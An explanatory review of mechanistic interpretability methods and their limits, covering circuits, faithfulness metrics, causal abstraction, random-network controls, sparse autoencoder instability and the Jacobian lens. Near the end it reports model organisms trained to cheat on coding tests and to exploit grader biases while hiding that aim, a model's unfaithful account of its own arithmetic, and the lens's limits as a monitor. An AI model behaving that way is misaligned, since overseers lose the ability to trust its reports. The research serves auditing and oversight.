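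Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. Given 10, 12, 30 and 7, the head puts nearly all its attention on 30, so the network outputs 30.

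The team wrote proofs that relied on this account to different degrees. Where a proof did not rely on it, the proof had to assume worst-case behaviour for that part of the network.

| How the proof works | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| Treats attention, copying and the direct path separately, and checks only inputs with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3 |
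| Also uses the fact that attention grows with the size of the number | about 2 million | 70.2 |

The first figure is the networks' true average accuracy, so the third proof fails to account for almost 30 percentage points. Much of the loss comes from small errors with no pattern. These mostly cancel in the real network, but a proof that doesn't show why they cancel has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix in a product of several with a simple approximation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

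A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is false, but a strong one that takes much less work than trying every input is very good evidence that the explanation is true and nearly complete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses such guarantees to test two earlier papers' differing explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Neither explanation alone yielded a useful guarantee. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed. For 45 per cent of their networks, they used this fuller account to prove an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, three times faster than trying every pair.

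*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image models and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous range of inputs, including images that nobody has tested. Such a proof shows that the circuit's parts are enough to match the full network within that range, but it doesn't show what those parts do.

### The indirect-object circuit

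These networks were trained on a single task. The first detailed mechanism for a task in a general language model came from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, in which John gives something away and the next word should be the other name. The model prefers the right name, Mary, 99.3 per cent of the time. Their circuit contains 26 of its 144 attention heads, and the main groups carry out three steps:

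- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John" and signal that the name has already appeared, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** move this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from John.
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

Two other groups help detect the repetition in a different way. Another two heads make the right name less likely, and eight backup heads take over when the name movers fail, which is a case of self-repair.

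The team traced these connections with path patching, which replaces the signal from one head to another along a chosen route and leaves other routes unchanged. They also tested some of the descriptions directly. If a name mover copies names, its weights should turn the vector for a name into a high score for that name. For the three name movers, the name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

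The average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit alone, so Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, differed from the full model by only 0.1. But it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete than that the larger one was.

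The full circuit also failed the hardest completeness test. Tests on random sets of heads and on whole groups found small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour. The circuit does not explain what the MLPs do. The researchers left them all running, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first.

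The account predicted a weakness. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when Mary is repeated too. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

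### Why the score of 87 per cent is not a fixed number

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varying how they ablated the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had replaced the activations of whole heads with averages, although their hypothesis was about particular connections between heads at particular words. When Miller and colleagues ablated everything except those connections, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score was lower when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every word.

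A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the results before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt, 75 and 200, and then averaging gives 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

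These differences arise partly because each kind of ablation tests the circuit on a different task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zero removes that information too.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers whose weights came from a known program, so the researchers knew the true circuit. In one transformer, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting it to zero, but not if ablation means copying its value from another input. Once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods recovered it perfectly. A faithfulness score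 is therefore meaningful only with a description of the ablation, the prompts and the averaging.

### Checking an algorithm step by step

Faithfulness compares a circuit's final output with the model's. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests whether a network's intermediate steps match those of a proposed algorithm. It needs a simple algorithm with named variables, a network, and a mapping from each variable to some of the network's activations.

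Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that it first computes V = a + b, stores V in activation h, and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 9). On the source, V is 9, so if the algorithm runs on the base but takes V from the source, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher runs the network on the base with h copied from the source run and checks whether it also gives 12. If h held b + c instead, the network would give 1 + 14 = 15. If h had no effect, it would give 6.

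The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two agree. For base x, source x′, network N and algorithm A, it is

IIA = average over pairs (x, x′) of 1[N(x | do(h := h(x′))) = A(x | do(V := V(x′)))],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. This is a more demanding test than ordinary patching, because the algorithm has to predict the new answer for every pair and not merely that something will change.

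The test's result depends on which algorithm is chosen. A clock network and a pizza network might both pass the test for an algorithm that computes a + b modulo 59 and reports it, since both contain that sum in some form. To distinguish them, the test would need an algorithm with a variable for something that only one of them computes, such as the midpoint. The mapping between network and algorithm must also be reasonably simple, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any network appear to run almost any algorithm.

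### Attribution graphs

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work on one type of sentence. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a more automatic approach in two papers in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its online collection of interpretability research. *Circuit Tracing* describes how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes in responding to one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model at the time.

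The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs. It works like a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict the MLPs' outputs rather than to reconstruct an activation. Putting its features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model whose parts should be easier to interpret.

In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement for a small research model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms at each layer so that the replacement reproduces the original's activations exactly. They also fix the attention at its values from the original run, which makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. For example, an input of 10 might be made up of 6 from one feature, 3 from another and 1 from an error term. The graph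 shows the largest contributions, and the researchers label the features and group similar ones.

Including the error terms makes the match with the original perfect on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The error terms have no interpretation, and a graph in which they contribute heavily leaves much of the computation unexplained. Because the attention is fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended where it did. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for adding that information, along with *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which studies how replacements of this kind can go wrong.

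To test a graph, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published mostly successes, so the examples in the papers are not typical.

In the graph for one of these examples, "36 + 59 =", there are two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works only on the last digits, with features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that promote answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

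Claude's account of how it added was plausible but, if the graph is right, not faithful. This is probably because the model learned to add by whatever means its weights allowed, but learned to explain addition from text written by people who carry the 1. The graph covers one sum in one model, so it doesn't show that Claude's accounts of other tasks are wrong.

Arora and colleagues checked another of Anthropic's examples without a replacement model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of the model's own neurons that map the city to its state, and steering these groups changed the answer. The same kind of intermediate step appeared in a different model and with a different method, so it is unlikely to be a product of Anthropic's feature dictionary.

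### Training networks to have simpler circuits

All these methods study networks that nobody designed to be understood. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025), an OpenAI team instead trained models to be easier to understand. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron connects to just a few others. Barez and colleagues class such training as interpretability by design.

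The team then removed parts of each network until only those needed for a simple task remained. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, an early MLP produces one signal that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end, where it determines the closing mark. This claim covers the full mechanism, and the circuit is small enough to check connection by connection.

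At the same overall loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. This implies that a long stretch of other text should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did.

Sparse networks are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size and take a lot of compute to train. The team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than commercial models have. The work shows that a network can learn language with circuits people can follow, but the circuits in Claude or GPT-2 may not be as simple. The results don't directly explain any existing model, though the team reported early attempts to link a sparse network to an ordinary one.

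### How size and breadth weaken the claim

Researchers can run the modular addition network on every input, which would expose any mistake in their explanation. This is impractical for language models. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ possible prompts of only four tokens. A proof would have to rely on an understanding of the network in place of the missing tests, and the worst-case errors that spoiled some proofs for a one-layer network could accumulate over many more layers. For language models, researchers have so far relied on averages over chosen prompts.

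The size of a model and the breadth of a behaviour pose separate problems. Arora and colleagues' small circuit for verb agreement was almost perfectly faithful and complete in a model with 8 billion parameters, because choosing a verb form in a few sentence patterns is a very narrow behaviour. We can infer little from that result about how the same model writes an essay. Even a narrow behaviour may have a different mechanism in a larger network. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the choice of name, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

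A claim such as "this is how the model refuses harmful requests" is broad, because requests vary without limit and refusing may involve several mechanisms that take over from one another. An attribution graph for one refused request can support a claim about that request. To support a claim about refusals in general, researchers would have to find the same steps across a varied sample of prompts, including those whose graphs made no sense, and then use those steps to predict which new requests the model will accept.

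## Whether the evidence rules out other explanations

Two rival explanations can both pass every test that researchers run on them. In the earlier example, where parts A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both have perfect faithfulness scores. A faithfulness score measures only how well one explanation matches the network. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out its rivals, except those that differ from it in ways that do not matter.

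The term comes from statistics. A statistical model with an unknown quantity θ is identifiable if different values of θ always predict different data:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

Suppose someone can observe only the sum of two numbers, and it is 10. The numbers could be 4 and 6, or 3 and 7, and observing the sum more times would not show which pair is correct. The observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as the value of one of the numbers.

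Two explanations can differ without conflicting. "It adds modulo 59" and "it uses the pizza method" can both be true of one network, because they describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call explanations incompatible only if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

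### The dead salmon and the untrained network

The simplest alternative to any explanation is that the method would have produced something similar from a network that had learned nothing. In a famous example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the researchers tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, about ten will pass.

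*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) argues that interpretability has the same problem. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. Several of the main directions along which its activations varied still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. This is probably because even a random network gives "awful" the same starting vector every time, so a probe can learn to recognise the word.

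Their remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If n of B copies score at least as high as the real network, then

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1).

A low p-value means that random computation rarely does as well as the real network. The test used 20 randomized copies of the network, so the real one had to beat all of them for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 (1/21 is 0.048). If one copy had done as well, p would have been 0.095.

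One test of a probe compares its results on a trained model with its results on randomised copies of that model. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised copies, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common label. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, which already contained some geographic information, but the real model's final layers still did significantly better.

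The sentiment result shows that this probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, though BERT may still have done so. The test uses a random network with the original labels, whereas the control tasks described earlier keep the network and randomise the labels. Méloux and colleagues call passing the test "a very low bar", since it rules out only one rival explanation.

### What the control showed for other methods

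Saliency maps, a form of input attribution, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps could still look plausible after they randomised the classifier's weights, as Méloux and colleagues recount. If a map outlines the dog in a photograph whatever the weights are, it can't explain how the classifier recognised the dog.

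Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether marked words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, though the gap was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a further control, in which a word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

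One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows how this can happen. It fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to label and requires no learning. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that a high average label score is not evidence of learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, where features in later layers fired on a wider range of words than in random models. Features in random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few.

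Randomising the autoencoder instead of the model reveals a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders in which either the features' directions or the weights that detect them are fixed at random values and only the rest is trained. These autoencoders were only 3 to 8 per cent worse than fully trained ones at detecting a concept from five features. One version, which allowed the random directions to shift slightly, preserved the model's predictions about as well as a fully trained autoencoder, and sometimes better. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the directions mean anything.

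### Features that change between training runs

If an autoencoder recovered the network's own features, training it again should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random initialization. They paired the features from two runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the features' directions and for the weights that detect them.

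Two runs shared 42 per cent of their features on one layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per run, and 30 per cent on a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 per run. Even across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an average run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. The feature it was matched with in the other run fired on short strings inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher with only one run could not tell that this feature might not appear in another.

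How much the features differ between training runs depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders that penalise large feature activations agreed more across runs than those that keep only the k largest. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the first type, found that runs shared over 90 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

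### Many circuits for one behaviour

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues did this with networks trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to work out "a or b" and "a and b", and answer 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another is to work out "a without b" and "b without a", and answer 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

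In one experiment, a network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 of its possible sub-networks, or circuits, computed XOR perfectly. The researchers searched for every way of interpreting each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. There were 159 ways of placing the algorithms in the network, and both algorithms got perfect scores on interchange interventions.

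Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The team also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

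These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so few cases can rule out an explanation. The number of explanations fell when networks had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four functions. The circuit search also accepted any circuit that reproduced the behaviour, without testing whether it was complete, so some of the circuits may be only part of the mechanism. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because interchange interventions are among the strictest tests in use.

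### Matching any network to any algorithm

In interchange interventions, researchers often rotate the activations first, so that a variable in the algorithm can correspond to a direction instead of particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function φ can replace the rotation. The experimenter applies φ to the activations from the base and source inputs, copies the coordinates assigned to the variable from source to base, and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation.

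They proved that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- Someone could put all possible inputs in a numbered list, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
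- The network gives the right answers in ordinary runs.

The first of the proof's two main steps is to choose φ so that each coordinate of φ(h) uniquely identifies the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Any variable of the algorithm can then be determined from any coordinate.

Second, after the swap, some coordinates hold the source's serial number and the rest hold the base's. No ordinary run produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can be defined to map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

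In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, an algorithm that stores a + b predicts 12 after the swap, and one that stores b + c predicts 15. One choice of the mapping φ makes the network output 12, and another makes it output 15. In both cases, φ performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be able to produce both outputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses an older version of this problem. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object can be said to run almost any program if any labelling of its physical states counts. Many philosophers assumed that causal requirements would block this argument. David Chalmers, for example, proposed that each component of a computation must correspond to its own component of the physical system. Interchange interventions impose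 a causal requirement, and φ assigns separate coordinates to separate variables, but the trivial matches remain. Chalmers could still object to these matches, because the coordinates need not be separate physical parts.

Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, using a second neural network as φ. They tested a simple algorithm for choosing between Mary and John. It matched Pythia models almost perfectly even when their weights were random. It also matched, though less closely, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

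However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find φ from limited data. On another task, an algorithm that stores a copy of the first input scored only about 50 per cent with every type of mapping tested.

### The sceptical argument and the replies

Someone could use these results to argue that mechanistic explanations are never established:

1. Researchers have established an explanation only if their evidence rules out every incompatible one.
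2. Their evidence consists of how well an explanation matches the network's outputs and the effects of interventions.
3. For any network, incompatible explanations match these equally well.
4. So researchers have not established how any network computes its answers.

Premise 3 is much broader than the evidence for it, which comes mostly from tiny networks and unrestricted mappings. If only linear mappings were allowed, the theorem would not apply. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task, as one would hope. An independent reason to prefer linear mappings is that attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction.

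But Sutter and colleagues point out that some information is not stored linearly. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss such a mechanism, but once they allow nonlinear ones, there is no principled limit on how complex the mappings can be. Linear mappings don't guarantee a unique explanation either. The subspace illusion involved a single direction, and the 85 XOR circuits were found by deleting parts of a network, without any mapping.

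Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Philosophers call simplicity an explanatory virtue, a quality that makes one explanation better than another that fits the same facts. Unification is another such virtue. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued that good explanations account for many facts with few assumptions. Bas van Fraassen replied that such virtues are reasons to use a theory but don't make it more likely to be true.

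If the mapping counts as part of the explanation, these virtues count strongly against Sutter and colleagues' trivial matches, whose mappings need a separate entry for each combination of inputs. They also favour Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, in which the same five frequencies explain the number vectors, the neurons and the results of ablation. But the simpler explanation can be false, as with the earlier suggestion that a network of this kind adds the numbers and subtracts twelve. Simplicity also does not decide between explanations that are almost equally simple. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

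Testing on new inputs is a better way to detect the trivial matches. Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly when all the names were new, so the new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones. This test can't help with XOR because there are no other inputs to try.

When two explanations fit the existing measurements, researchers need a new kind of measurement. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Zhong and colleagues used logits to distinguish the clock and pizza methods, which give the same answers.

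One response to evidence that fits several explanations is to drop the requirement that there be a single correct one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Interpretability researchers could likewise accept several equivalent explanations of a network if those explanations agree on what matters.

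Sparse autoencoders may be an example of this. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random start. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They compared only the features' directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features came back in nearly every run, while a smaller group came back in almost none. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

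The unstable features also had something in common across runs. Individually they differed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Suppose one run finds the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another finds

(0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67).

The highest similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no feature reappears at a threshold of 0.7. However, both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so the evidence identifies the space but not the individual directions.

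Suppose one proposed circuit contains only component A and another contains only component B. They predict the same ordinary outputs but different results if someone ablates A. Either may be good enough for predicting ordinary outputs, but anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know which circuit is right, or that both are incomplete.

In the salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify three things: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

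error(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researchers have agreed don't matter. If several are tied, the researchers should report that uncertainty, much as clinical researchers report a confidence interval for a trial. For the XOR network, all 85 circuits produce the same output for the inputs 1 and 0, but the evidence doesn't determine which neuron, if any, computes "a or b".

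## Descriptions of internal states in ordinary words

Some interpretability methods describe an activation in words, either as a list such as "spider, web, legs" or as a sentence such as "the model suspects that this is a test". These descriptions are much easier to read than a circuit, and probably easier to believe. But the words may be a guess based on the prompt, or they may describe something in the activation that the model isn't using.

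### Reading activations with the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the matrix that normally scores tokens from the final residual stream, W_U, and applies it to the stream h at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, which is roughly true near the end of the network but not near the beginning.

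Another method, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. This makes it good at predicting the output but less useful for finding the steps that lead to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the network. The logit lens showed fragments such as "valea" at first, then "Mars" and then "red" in later layers.

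Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final residual stream. For each layer they compute a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all token positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in the final stream changes per unit of a tiny change in each number at layer ℓ. The lens is then

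J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging over many prompts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 1,000 prompts, and also raises the score of "eight" by 5 in the 10 prompts about legs. On any one of those 10, the direction would look more like a direction for "eight" than for "spider". Over all 1,000, the average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "eight".

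A J-lens readout is therefore evidence about what the model is disposed to say. If "spider" ranks first, the activation lies far along a direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. The readout does not show that the model uses that direction for its current task.

Each token has one such direction per layer. The team uses the name J-space for the activations that can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. They argue that it resembles the global workspace of neuroscience, a limited store of information that many processes in the brain can read and that people can report on.

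### Swapping and suppressing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the model's output by swapping pairs of them. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap makes it 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the swap, it answered 6, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions spiders or ants. In a rhyming couplet, swapping "fight" and "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

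The team then tried 50 prompts with one unspoken step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that the replacement implied in 54 per cent of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70 per cent.

Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model represents the spider before the answer. If the "spider" swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction, both swaps should work at the same depth.

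They also tested whether the J-space is special or whether any representation of the concept would work as well. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table shows how often each swap changed the answer as predicted, over 90 prompts.

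| What they swapped | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| The direction for the word itself | 60 |
| The J-space part of the average | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6 |

This is strong evidence that, for these questions, a small and readable part of the activation does most of the work.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. The team showed Sonnet a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both cases, so a reader could not have told from the word list which task depended on it.

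In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position over a range of layers, except directions for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage barely changed.

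Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but not automatic processing. They concede that they can't predict which of the two a new task will require. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic", but then the claim that automatic processing doesn't depend on the J-space would be true by definition.

### Word lists from models with hidden traits

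The team also applied the lens to two model organisms. The first was trained on invented documents about cheating on coding tests, and then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The team gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its reply begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the lens's top ten words at that point. These words appeared often, but almost never appeared for a comparison model without this training.

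They describe the words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words were already common after the model had read the documents and before reinforcement learning began, so their use could reflect what the model had read about coding as much as any intent.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" These words never appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens did not show them in the model with the hidden aim.

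In both cases the team knew what to look for. The second model's top words were mostly ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know about the hidden aim might have missed the two relevant words.

Readers can quickly make up a story from a list of words, as the experiment that produced "damn" shows. The researchers told a model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept was among the top five words in nearly all of the 40 trials. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. These words never appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

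Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call the result a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model represents something about its own processing. They describe this reading as more speculative than their others because they have not shown that the model's failure to suppress the concept causes the words. The instruction alone might cause them, so saying that the model noticed its failure and was annoyed goes beyond the evidence. The model almost never suppressed the concept, so there are hardly any successes to compare with the failures. An easier version, in which the model succeeded about half the time, could show whether "damn" appears mainly after failures.

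### What the lens misses

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. The lens's list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" would look the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Gurnee and colleagues add that some readouts make no sense to them, and that those from the first third of the network are mostly noise. They don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

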